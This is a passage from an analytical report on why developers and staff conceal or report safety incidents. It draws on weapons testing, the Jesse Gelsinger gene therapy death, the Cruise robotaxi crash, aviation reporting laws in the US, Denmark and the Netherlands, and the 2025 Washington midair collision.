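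DarkStar's testers reported their concerns, and managers heard them. The safety board that investigated the crash blamed schedule and budget, and GAO's account gives no sign that anyone concealed the testers' warnings. The THAAD missile defense program followed a similar course. An early deadline led managers to drop ground tests, and eight flight tests in a row then failed. The failures nearly ended the program, but the Army continued it. The missile hit its target in its last two tests of 1999, after eight years of development instead of four.

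Managers of the Navy's SLAM-ER missile program knew of serious problems from an earlier missile but left them out of the test plan and repeatedly refused the testers' requests to investigate them. When the missile later did badly in realistic trials, program officials believed the testers were trying to kill the program. Leaving known problems out of the tests is closer to concealment, but GAO attributed the refusals to funding and schedule pressure.

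GAO contrasted these programs with a few successful companies. Boeing's managers called the problems they found in developing the 777 airliner "gems to be mined". DuPont often rewarded teams for showing that it should stop funding their own projects. Levitt and Snyder's model has a similar arrangement, in which a sponsor pays a manager for an honest warning that leads to cancellation. GAO thought candor came more easily at these companies because they committed to a product at the start, so one failed test did not threaten the product's funding. But GAO had chosen the companies for their good results, and an airliner manufacturer has more dependable customers than an experimental weapons program does.

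Neither GAO's work nor the two scandals can show how often managers conceal a failure. The Osprey records became public because somebody made a recording and sent it to the Navy, and the A-12 overrun came out because the contractors could no longer hide it. There is no scandal to study when concealment succeeds, or when managers report a serious fault, repair it and carry on with the program, so the famous cases could make concealment seem either rarer or more common than it is.

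In 2000, GAO first proposed keeping major tests out of the budget year in which officials made major funding decisions. That would have given a manager time to fix a fault before anyone could use the test result against the program. The Pentagon objected that this would delay weapons and raise their cost, and GAO instead demanded that weapons reach a set level of maturity before major approvals. In December 2025, GAO made 13 more recommendations, mainly about the Pentagon's testing policies, according to Breaking Defense's *To field weapons quicker, Pentagon should improve testing and evaluation process* (2025).

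## Gene therapy and driverless cars: reporting before and after one event stopped a program

Fahey warned that one serious accident could keep armed robots out of the Army for 10 or 20 years. Gene therapy had a similar setback after a volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in 1999. The CRISPR researcher Jennifer Doudna recalled in Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019) that the death made the field "go away, mostly, for at least a decade". After his death, federal officials discovered that researchers had not told one of the two agencies overseeing them about hundreds of earlier deaths and illnesses.

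### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, usually with a disabled virus as the carrier. Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a mild form of an inherited disorder in which ammonia builds up in the blood. He joined a University of Pennsylvania trial to find a safe dose of a virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene. Because it was a safety study, he did not expect it to improve his health.

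On September 13, 1999, doctors infused the virus into the artery that supplies Gelsinger's liver, according to *The Gelsinger Case* (Steinbrook, 2008). He was the 18th volunteer and the second to receive the highest dose. Within a day he was jaundiced and confused. His immune system reacted severely to the virus, several organs failed, and he died on September 17.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials, halted the study within days of the death. Four months later, in January 2000, it stopped every human trial at the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy because inspectors had found many violations of research rules. The university tried to reopen the program but gave up clinical trials that May, and the institute closed in 2002.

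Gene therapy's lost decade also had more than one cause. Government advisers recommended that trials using the same kind of virus continue, with greater caution. In a later French trial of ten children, gene therapy corrected a severe immune disorder, but four developed leukemia and one died.

### 691 events and 39 prompt reports

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, responded to Gelsinger's death by asking researchers who used adenoviruses, the type of virus in the Penn trial, for their safety data. The researchers disclosed 691 serious adverse events from the previous seven years, a category that includes deaths, life-threatening illnesses and hospital stays, whatever their cause. NIH required researchers to report such events immediately, but they had done so for only 39 of the 691, according to BBC News' *Hundreds of gene therapy experiments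 failed* (2000). In March 2000 NIH raised the total for adenovirus trials to 970, according to California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS*.

The researchers in these figures stayed silent about bad news before the FDA stopped Penn's trials, so the shutdown cannot have caused their silence. They could have hidden the news to save their programs because they already feared a shutdown, but showing that requires separate evidence.

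One way to look for the threat's effect on reporting is to check whom gene therapy researchers told about incidents. They had to report to two agencies with different rules, which an NIH working group set out in *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000).

| | NIH | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The investigator | The sponsor, often a company |
| Which events | All serious ones, whatever the cause | Serious, unexpected ones associated with the treatment |
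| Deadline | Immediately | 7 days if fatal or life-threatening, otherwise 15 |
| Are reports public? | Yes | Generally only with the sponsor's permission |
| Can it stop a trial? | No, though it can withdraw research money | Yes |

The Los Angeles Times' *Six Gene Therapy Deaths Not Reported to U.S.* (1999) describes six deaths in heart studies led by Ronald Crystal in New York and Jeffrey Isner in Boston. Both researchers said they had told the FDA, the agency from which a researcher who feared a shutdown had most reason to hide events. NIH did not learn of the deaths at the time. Both men believed that the patients' existing illnesses were to blame and that they therefore had no duty to tell NIH. Isner also called the omission an oversight, and Crystal said the drug company sponsoring his study was responsible for reporting.

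This pattern suggests that researchers feared publicity more than the FDA. Crystal and Isner had each helped found a gene therapy company, and they were racing to grow new blood vessels around blocked ones. California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY* reported that some researchers admitted news of deaths, even unrelated ones, could "shake investor confidence". Investors can end a program too, so fear of cancellation may still have contributed to the late reports, though nobody has established how many it explains.

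In early September 1999, days before Gelsinger received the virus at Penn, NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee objected to sponsors marking their reports confidential. The committee discussed gene therapy trials in public, and marking a report confidential kept the event out of that discussion. Even before any death had closed a program, sponsors were evidently trying to avoid public review.

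### Confusion and very ill patients

Some researchers told reporters they had thought their duty to report ended when the advisory committee lost its power to approve or reject each gene therapy trial. NIH began moving to end that power in 1996 and removed it in 1997. Their excuse is weak, because NIH stated the duty in its letters to researchers. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that researchers had stopped taking the committee seriously, California Healthline reported.

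Amy Patterson, who ran the NIH office that received the reports, acknowledged widespread under-reporting at the same hearing. In *Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D.* (2000), she pointed out that the duty to report had never depended on the committee's power to approve trials. That is a good answer to researchers who claimed the duty had lapsed, but it does not address Walters's explanation of why they ignored it. Comparing reporting before and after 1997 would help test both explanations, but the published totals combine all seven years.

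The patients' illnesses better explain much of the gap. Most volunteers in gene therapy trials were already very sick, and Patterson said that most of the reported events came from their disease getting worse, other drugs such as chemotherapy, or known side effects such as fever. In a Houston lung cancer trial, 38 of 48 patients died. The company that ran the trial said they had "end-stage cancer", according to California Healthline. Researchers first thought three of the deaths might be related to the treatment, then concluded that none was, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (2000).

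Of the 970 events, 85 were serious, unexpected and possibly associated with gene therapy, and only one more, Gelsinger's death, was definitely associated with it. The FDA's rule for prompt reporting covered roughly these 86 events, while NIH's covered all 970. Much of the apparent underreporting therefore reflects the breadth of NIH's rule, which required researchers to report even deaths they had expected and did not attribute to their treatment.

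The breadth of the rule cannot explain every failure to report on time. Even if all 39 prompt reports concerned those 86 events, researchers would have failed to report 47 of them to NIH on time, which is more than half. (This assumes that the events NIH added when it raised the total were also late.) NIH had a good reason for wanting the doubtful cases. A researcher who sees one patient die of liver failure may reasonably blame the cancer, but someone who sees similar deaths in six trials may suspect the virus. Patterson told The Washington Post, in the article that the Los Angeles Times reprinted, that without news of other people's trials "you can't put two and two together".

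### What Penn did not tell the FDA

In March 2000 an FDA official, Jay Siegel, said that the agency had received all the necessary reports in time, according to Lisa Seachrist of BioWorld. This cannot be true of Penn, whose researchers, Steinbrook writes, failed to tell the FDA immediately when earlier volunteers suffered serious liver toxicity. He writes that they also failed to report promptly that monkeys given a much higher dose of adenovirus had developed liver failure and that some had died.

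The liver toxicity is more relevant to the fear of cancellation than any of the 691 events. The trial's rules required the researchers to pause the study if volunteers' liver tests became that abnormal. Reporting the toxicity promptly would therefore have stopped the trial, at least for a while, a threat Penn's researchers faced before any accident had happened. If they had reported it promptly, Gelsinger might never have received the virus.

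The researchers reported Gelsinger's death immediately and told NIH that they believed the treatment had caused it. But a volunteer's death is much harder to hide than an abnormal blood test, so their candor about the death is weak evidence that they hadn't concealed the earlier results. The delay in reporting those results also doesn't prove that they wanted to avoid a pause. They may have misjudged how serious the results were, since the earlier volunteers had recovered.

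The Justice Department alleged that the toxicity should have ended the study and that reports to the FDA, NIH and the hospitals' review boards had misrepresented the findings, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005). The university paid $517,496, and the Children's National Medical Center in Washington, where one of the researchers worked, paid $514,622. James Wilson, who headed the institute and sponsored the trial, accepted five years of restrictions on his research with human subjects. None of them admitted the allegations.

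Wilson also held a stake in Genovo, a company that helped fund the trial, though he denied that money influenced any clinical decision. In August 2000, three months after Penn gave up clinical trials, another company agreed to buy Genovo and offered Wilson stock then valued at about $13.5 million. The end of the program did not by itself wipe out his investment, though the stock later lost most of its value.

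### Reporting after the shutdown

Researchers sent NIH 103 reports on their own initiative in 1999 and 464 in roughly the first ten weeks of 2000. The increase suggests that Penn's punishment did not frighten other researchers into silence. The number of illnesses cannot have grown that fast, so researchers must have become more willing to report, or caught up on events they had not reported earlier. But NIH had sent them stern reminders and Congress was investigating at the same time as Penn's punishment, so the increase does not show which of these pressures led to more reports.

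Some members of the NIH working group thought that only the FDA should receive reports, because reporting to two agencies confused researchers and did little for safety. The majority wanted NIH to keep receiving them, since the FDA could not publish what it learned. They recommended one set of requirements for both agencies and a panel of experts to interpret the reports before publication. Three members wanted the public to see all serious events as soon as possible, without patients' names, even if no one blamed the treatment. Writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, Peter Lurie argued in *Letter in the Washington Post on Death of Jesse Gelsinger in Study* (2000) that the real problem was the FDA's own failure to disclose.

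The advisory committee soon dropped its demand for immediate reports of every serious event and asked only for those related to the treatment, according to BioCentury's *RAC retreats a bit on adverse events* (2000). The industry group BIO wrote that NIH proposed in December 2000 to match its definition and deadlines to the FDA's. The scandal thus led NIH to narrow the reporting rule that researchers had ignored. The change probably made the rule easier to obey but left out some of the doubtful cases that Patterson had wanted to compare.

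NIH and the FDA opened a public database of gene therapy trials in 2004. In 2019, NIH ended its separate review and reporting requirements, which by then largely duplicated the FDA's. Since then, the public has depended more on companies to announce deaths, and publicly traded companies also have duties to their investors.

### Deaths in 2025

Sarepta Therapeutics announced patient deaths unevenly in 2025. In March and June it announced that two teenage boys had died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, its gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. A man in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy also died of liver failure. The company did not mention his death on July 16, when it told investors of 500 job cuts and a new safety warning for Elevidys. Journalists reported the death within two days. Sarepta said it had already told the FDA, much as Crystal and Isner had said in 1999.

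The FDA then asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys. The company refused at first and agreed a few days later, but before the end of July the FDA allowed it to resume treating boys who could still walk. Sarepta's shares had fallen by about a third on the day the third death became widely known. The FDA's request became public the same day, so the drop cannot be attributed to the late disclosure alone.

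Other companies disclosed trouble sooner and kept their programs. Rocket Pharmaceuticals announced in May 2025 that a patient had died in its trial for Danon disease, a heart disorder. The FDA halted the trial and let it restart in August. Intellia Therapeutics, which edits genes inside the body, announced in October that it had paused two large trials because a patient had a severe liver reaction. In November it announced that the patient had died. The FDA allowed one of the trials to resume in January 2026. A death still halts a gene therapy trial, but may now do so for months rather than years. Companies therefore have less to fear from reporting honestly than Penn's researchers did, although a small company can run out of money during even a short pause.

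### The Cruise robotaxi

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet beneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

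Cruise employees met city, state and federal officials the next day. More than 100 people at the company already knew about the dragging, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate. The employees planned to show officials the full video instead of describing what happened. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody told the officials that the car had dragged her. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

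California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver because it considered the cars unsafe and believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country, and its chief executive resigned in November.

| Consequence | Date | Response to the crash or to the account of it? |
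|---|---|---|
| California suspends the driverless permits | October 2023 | Both |
| Cruise recalls 950 cars to correct the software | November 2023 | The crash |
| $112,500 penalty from California's utilities commission | June 2024 | The account |
| $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA | September 2024 | The account |
| $500,000 criminal fine | November 2024 | The account |
| GM stops paying for robotaxis | December 2024 | Neither, by GM's explanation |

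The injured woman also received a settlement, which the press reported as $8 million to $12 million, so Cruise paid more in direct payments for the crash than for its incomplete account. The account probably did more damage to its permits, because Cruise corrected its software within weeks, but a regulator that no longer trusts a company cannot easily judge whether a correction works. Still, the state had also called the cars unsafe, so it might have suspended the permits even after a full account on October 3, though perhaps for less time.

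Investigators disagreed about whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel found no proof of a deliberate attempt to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials, and found that managers had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the original collision. But in its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission suggests more than confusion, although companies sometimes accept a prosecutor's wording to avoid a trial. A wish to protect the company's reputation explains the silence at least as well as fear that the program would end.

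The crash did not end the program directly, either. Cruise resumed driving in other cities in 2024 with people behind the wheel. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis that December, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. Because of the suspension, Cruise had lost more than a year of driverless service and many of its senior managers, which must have made further spending harder to justify.

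### The price of discovered concealment

At both Penn and Cruise, the authorities learned of the accident almost at once but were slower to learn a damaging fact that the developer knew. Penn's researchers delayed reporting an earlier warning that could have prevented a death, so Penn is the better evidence about near misses. Cruise left part of the accident out of its account, which makes it more useful for understanding how a company behaves after an accident.

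Neither case shows that one accident is enough to end a program. The FDA stopped the Penn institute's clinical trials after finding violations, and GM gave up on Cruise 14 months after the accident, partly because of cost. But both developers lost their permission to operate partly because officials no longer trusted them. These cases give developers more reason to fear being caught concealing an incident than reporting it honestly.

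The fines alone were too small to teach that lesson, and losing permits and trials was a far heavier punishment. Cruise's three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, roughly 0.02% of what GM had spent on the company, whereas the earlier payoff example assumed a penalty worth a fifth of the program. The two institutions in the Gelsinger case paid about $1 million in total, more than five years after the death.

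Such a heavy punishment can also keep a developer quiet after it misses a reporting deadline, because a late report reveals that it concealed the incident. In 1999, NIH partly avoided this problem by asking every researcher using adenoviruses to report past events at the same time, so a late report did not single anyone out. It received 652 overdue reports. In February 2000, it announced it would extend the request to more than 400 trials.

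## Aviation: what happened to reporting when protection was given or taken away

Several governments have given people in aviation new protection for their reports, or removed it, on a known date. A sudden change in the number of reports after such a date should mostly reflect people's willingness to report, but the counts are patchy, and governments often changed other rules at the same time. The protections also covered individuals, who feared a fine, a trial or a newspaper story. A controller's report did not put Amsterdam's airport at risk of closure, for example, so these cases are only indirect evidence about how people report when they fear that their program will end.

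### Near midair collisions in the United States

American officials have twice protected people who reported near midair collisions. Both times, they withdrew the protection within four years.

In February 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the safety rules, promised people who reported near collisions that it would keep their names secret and not use their reports to punish them, though it could still act on evidence from other sources. The Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was then called, took over the rules and ended this protection in July 1959. According to the agency's *Special Civil Air Regulation SR-416A* (1959), the Board thought that further statistics would be "merely repetitious of existing data". The agency had also begun investigating near collisions itself, and its investigators could recommend punishment.

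By the end of 1967, the FAA believed that it was missing many incidents. Its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) explained that people seemed to fear enforcement, and that those who did report often left out useful details. From January 1, 1968, the FAA promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near midair collision, even if a later investigation revealed a violation. One pilot's report could therefore protect the pilot of the other aircraft too. The FAA also agreed to keep a report from the public if the reporter asked in writing.

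The FAA first made this offer for one year and later extended it to the end of 1971. The extension was meant to measure whether the changes the FAA had made after studying the 1968 reports were working, according to its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969). The official chronology reproduced in *FAA History Lesson* states that the FAA saw no need to continue because data from later years had confirmed the 1968 findings. In a new circular, also called *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972), the FAA promised to respond to reports with corrections rather than discipline, but pilots had to rely on that promise without formal immunity.

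This episode cannot show whether immunity brought in more reports, because no readily available yearly count runs from before 1968 to after 1971. The FAA's *Near midair collision report of 1968* (1969) covers only one year. The yearly table in Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, starts in 1973, and the government series *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* starts in 1980. The FAA's statement that fear was keeping reports down is some evidence, but the agency made it before the trial began.

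In May 1971 the British MP Norman Tebbit asked the government to suspend discipline for a trial period, to find out how many "air misses" there really were. The minister, Anthony Grant, refused and said there was no evidence that discipline deterred pilots from reporting, according to Hansard (1971). Tebbit replied that air traffic controllers had told him it did. The Americans were then in the fourth year of such a trial, and comparing yearly totals might have helped to settle the matter.

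The FAA's reason for stopping makes sense if the reports were a survey, which can end once the pattern is clear. It makes less sense if they were also meant to warn of new hazards, such as the badly worded clearance that had nearly caught out a United crew before the TWA crash in 1974. The pattern was also open to doubt. The FAA found that most of the hazardous near misses reported in 1968 took place in crowded airspace near large airports with air traffic control, but the NTSB found that most of that year's 38 midair collisions took place at or near airports without it. Near misses and collisions may happen in different places, or pilots at small airports may have noticed or reported fewer of their near misses.

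Later counts had a different fault, because the FAA left out some reports that pilots had filed. After the government fired three-quarters of its air traffic controllers for striking in 1981, the FAA cited a drop in near midair collision reports as a sign that flying was as safe as before. The Aviation Consumer Action Project doubted this. It used the Freedom of Information Act to get the original field reports from three of the FAA's nine regions, and found many that the agency had never entered in its database. Moore explains that the FAA had counted only the incidents its inspectors had finished investigating, and that some reports never reached Washington.

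The FAA then raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its count for 1984 from 299 to 589. Pilots had already reported these incidents, so giving them more immunity would not have fixed the count. The FAA corrected it because outsiders had a legal right to see the documents, which supports the case for public accountability. A drop in any total in this field may likewise come from how officials count reports, rather than from fewer incidents or less reporting by pilots.

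In 1979 the FAA narrowed the immunity for people who reported to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, but this clearly did not ruin the system. According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, it was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year before the change, although its designers had expected only 2,000, and the total eventually reached about 32,000 a year. This suggests that broad immunity was not the main reason people reported. But growth over many years could hide a temporary fall, and air traffic grew as well. The system probably survived partly because NASA went on protecting reporters' names and partly because few reporters needed the immunity. Eisenbraun cites a finding that only about 3% of the reports concerned matters of FAA enforcement.

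### Denmark loses secrecy and restores it

In the 1990s Danish pilots reported safety problems to their airlines and the authorities, although no law protected the pilots from prosecution or the reports from release to the press. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration to reveal what the reports contained. Henning Christensen, a director at the administration, writes in *Learning from Incidents* (2007) that aircraft operators then reproached it and accident investigators stopped giving it additional information. There were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

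The collapse in reporting by Danish pilots is some of the best evidence in aviation that publicity can deter people from reporting even when the rules on punishment stay the same. Reporting did not collapse when the FAA opened its bird strike database to the public in 2009, but a Danish pilot's report, unlike most bird strike reports, might describe the pilot's own mistake.

This evidence is limited, however. Christensen gives the fall as a fraction, without the totals before and after, and does not compare Denmark with a neighbour that kept its reports secret. If the administration had been counting events it learned about from the accident investigators, their withdrawal would explain part of the fall. The administration also wanted a new law, and a sharp fall in reporting strengthened its case.

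Parliament passed that law unanimously in 2001, and it took effect in August. Denmark described it two years later to a conference of the UN's aviation agency, in ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The law made three changes:

- Pilots, controllers and others had to report safety occurrences, and failing to do so became illegal.
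- The authorities could no longer disclose the reports.
- Prosecutors could not charge people on the basis of their own reports.

According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, an official who leaked a report could face punishment. The public lost access to the reports and instead got an annual summary without names. Starting in 2004, the administration added analysis and an account of its own actions to the summary.

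The administration received 3,617 reports in 2002. By late March 2007 it had received 20,722 in all, an average of about 3,700 a year. Reporting therefore rose soon after the law changed and then stayed roughly level, which suggests that the increase came from the new rules rather than from a gradual growth in trust.

The size of the rise is harder to establish. About 69% of the 2002 reports concerned flight operations, and Denmark told the conference that these had increased by more than 75% compared with the old flight reports, but did not say which year it was using for comparison. If it was 1998, when reports had fallen by half, a rise of 75% would have brought them back to only about 88% of their 1996 level. Much of the improvement may therefore have been recovery from the damage done in 1997. Another 24% of the reports concerned air traffic control, and most of these described types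 of occurrence that nobody had previously reported to the administration. These reports may have resulted from the system covering more people rather than from anyone becoming more candid.

Because Denmark made the three changes at once, we cannot tell from the totals which one mattered. A legal duty would bring in reports from people who had never bothered to write them, secrecy would bring back those who had stopped after 1997, and immunity would reassure pilots who had broken a rule. Denmark could have separated these effects by introducing the changes at different times, or for pilots first and controllers later. Secrecy probably contributed, since reports fell in 1998 when it was lost. The duty probably had more effect on reports of events that other people could also see, because a pilot who is the only witness can ignore it with little risk of getting caught.

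Reports can be useful once the rules have settled, as they were for runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway when it should not. The administration found that incursions mainly involved leisure flying and were concentrated at one airport with a complicated layout, and it ran a safety campaign in the autumn of 2002. Reported incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. The early rise may have come from pilots who had just learned what to report. The later fall is more likely to be a real improvement because the reporting rules for pilots had hardly changed, although pilots may also have lost interest in reporting after the campaign ended.

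### The Dutch prosecutions

In 1998 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was taking off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. They stopped in time. Dutch prosecutors later brought criminal charges against the air traffic controllers involved. The court found them "not to be devoid of blame" but did not punish them, according to Moxon of the news service FlightGlobal.

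Moxon writes that controllers then sent in 50% fewer incident reports. Eric Kroese, the head of LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation, told a workshop, "We are still suffering because of it." The controllers could not have hidden this incident, because an airline crew had seen the 747. Prosecutors were therefore responding to the event, not to a confession. If the prosecution still discouraged controllers from reporting their own mistakes, they evidently expected prosecutors to treat self-reported events the same way.

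Several publications repeat the 50% figure, but they do not independently confirm it. Those that name a source cite LVNL, which employed the controllers and objected to the prosecution. None gives the number of reports before or after. A fall from 40 reports to 20 would be much weaker evidence than a fall from 2,000 to 1,000, because small counts vary proportionally more from year to year.

The accounts also disagree about the timing and even about the number of defendants.

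| Account | Controllers | When reporting fell |
|---|---|---|
| FlightGlobal, citing the Dutch agency | Three | After a prosecution in 2000 |
| SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* | More than one | During the years of legal proceedings |
| A guide to good practice on SKYbrary | Three | After convictions in 2002 |
| Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) | Two | No fall mentioned |

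A fall in reports that began in 2000 would be a reaction to the charges, while one that began in 2002 would be a reaction to the verdict. If reports fell gradually over all those years, there may also have been other causes, such as a change in traffic or in the reporting form.

The only comparison is a rough one with Europe as a whole. Erik Merckx, who ran safety enhancement at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told FlightGlobal that no such fall had appeared there. This makes a Dutch cause more likely, and the prosecution is the obvious candidate. But Eurocontrol's reporting program was still new, and new programs tend to collect more reports each year, which could have hidden a similar fall in other countries.

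In *What is the Relationship Between the Increased Use of the Penal Code*, Houtman (2009) found that heavier use of criminal law went together with less willingness to report in some fields. The study drew on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires with pilots, controllers, prosecutors, judges and others. Houtman had spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before moving to LVNL. The evidence is mostly qualitative and concerns what people in the industry believed.

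One of Houtman's interviews suggests that a criminal law may have little effect on reporting until prosecutors use it against a colleague, because people cannot fear a law they have not heard of. Houtman asked a 28-year-old pilot about an invented fatal collision in which another aircraft had hit hers. She said she would tell the police everything. When Houtman explained that an honest account could lead to her arrest for involuntary manslaughter, she was appalled and said she had never realised this.

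Dutch controllers could still be prosecuted after the case, but according to SKYbrary it helped to develop a role for a "judge of instruction", who takes advice from an industry panel and decides whether a prosecutor may go ahead. LVNL had argued that prosecutors should have charged the organisation instead of its employees. That would have removed much of the threat to the controllers, but it would have given LVNL's managers a new reason to worry about what their staff wrote down. In 2024 LVNL's safety manager, Job Brüggen, was a guest speaker at the Public Prosecution Service's symposium, where attendees were told that LVNL's staff now dared to be open about their errors. Nobody has published counts over time that show whether or when reporting recovered.

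### What pilots admit in surveys

Surveys can capture events that go uncounted. *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* compares online questionnaire answers from 539 pilots based in Europe with answers from an earlier study in Australia.

| | European pilots | Australian pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Had failed to report, or had under-reported, safety information | 33% | 53% |
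| Trusted their airline's just culture | 84% | 57% |

European law defines just culture and protects staff who report, and Australian law did not do the same. The law may explain the difference of 20 percentage points, but the researchers say that its effect is unknown. They had no survey of European pilots from before the law, so Europeans may always have reported more. The two studies took place at different times, and pilots who choose to answer a questionnaire about safety may not be typical of either group. Airlines in the two places may also differ in how they treat staff, whatever the law requires. A better test would be to ask pilots in one country the same questions before and after it changed its law.

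The percentages are also shares of pilots, not events, so the 33% doesn't mean that a third of safety events in Europe go unreported. A pilot who left out one detail in a 30-year career would count the same toward that figure as one who hides every mistake.

If both European percentages refer to the whole sample, they add up to 117%, so at least 17% of the pilots trusted their airline's just culture and had still withheld or softened something. Fear of punishment by the airline probably does not explain why most of them did so, unless they had only recently come to trust the airline. They may have found the form tedious, thought the event too small to mention or expected nobody to act on it. Legal protection would not change any of these reasons.

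### The close calls before the Washington collision

On the night of January 29, 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

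The Black Hawk was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River that crossed beneath the approach to runway 33. Helicopters were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet there. A helicopter over the riverbank at 200 feet would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach. The Black Hawk was above the limit, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the board's analysis of records from before the accident. Pilots and controllers had reported close calls through several channels, and automatic systems had recorded many more.

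| Source of the data | Period | What it recorded near the airport | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airline safety programs | February 2020 to October 2024 | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | 85 |
| Radar-based flight data | January 2018 to February 2025 | Airplanes and helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 1,000 feet of each other | 4,067, including 348 within 500 feet |
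| An FAA system that looks for risky encounters | October 2021 to December 2024 | Airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | About 390 a month |
| Ground receivers | April 2023 to March 2025 | Cockpit warnings telling a crew to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | About 15 a month |

The pilots filed about 18 reports a year, but there were about 49 encounters within 500 feet a year, even averaged over the whole period. Under-reporting cannot explain the whole gap, because some pilots did not know they had anything to report. A jet crew may never see a dark helicopter below them, and the pilots of an aircraft without the warning system may never learn that it set off another crew's alarm. Other pilots may have thought such encounters too ordinary to mention.

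Reporting was weakest in the Army. The brigade's safety manager knew of no reports from its pilots of near midair collisions around the airport. The Army did not collect flight data from its helicopters for safety monitoring, so it did not know how often they flew above the altitude limit on Route 4. Pilots described safety paperwork as mostly the job of their company's safety officer. Nothing in Homendy's account suggests that they were afraid to report, but the NTSB did not determine whether they were. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommends that the Army survey its helicopter pilots to find out what keeps them from using the reporting systems.

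A confidential program can evidently collect hundreds of reports while some people in the same organisation are afraid of their managers. The airport's controllers said they were comfortable using their confidential reporting program, which received 520 reports about the airport between January 2011 and August 2023. But some staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems. One air traffic safety specialist would not talk until her retirement was final. She then described several occasions when staff had not reported events as the rules required, and said that people who objected to unsafe practices were harassed.

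Controllers had openly asked the FAA to move Route 4, so fear does not explain why it stayed where it was. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. A working group of tower controllers then proposed moving or closing that part of the route, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that senior managers never explained why they did not adopt it. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that the hotspot label was for ground movements.

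The automatic records did not prompt action either. Between June 2022 and May 2025 the FAA's risk-detection system produced 874 preliminary reports for the area around the airport, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, not how close the aircraft had come to hitting each other. The FAA had not used its radar data to track close encounters. Its orders required annual reviews of the helicopter routes, but it could not produce records of them. The airline had no access to the radar data, and the Army had not asked for any.

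The NTSB put the FAA's decisions first in its statement of probable cause. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review its routes and data regularly, and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a midair collision. The air traffic system also relied too much on pilots to see and avoid one another. The board named further causes:

- The helicopter crew did not keep clear of the jet as they had undertaken to do.
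- One controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, and the tower team lost track of the danger under the workload.
- The Army had not made sure its pilots knew how far their altimeters could be wrong.

The main problem was that people had reported the danger and the FAA had not dealt with it, as with Southwest Airlines' overdue inspections. In 1969 the FAA had traced most of the hazardous near misses reported the year before to controlled traffic mixing with aircraft flying under visual rules near large airports, and Route 4 created the same mixture beside Washington's airport. After the collision, the FAA took about six weeks to remove the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts. In Washington the FAA was also judging its own work, since it designed the helicopter routes, employed the controllers and decided what their reports meant.

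The NTSB made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. In one, it asked the FAA to define a close encounter by objective criteria and to publish a database of where such encounters occur. If the FAA builds the database from radar data, the public will be able to see a dangerous route without waiting for a pilot to report it or for an official to classify the report.

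## Hospitals: how much goes unreported, and whether fear is the reason

Hospitals are a good place for record audits because patients' charts show many injuries that staff never report. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has twice compared charts with incident reports nationwide.

### How much harm the reports miss

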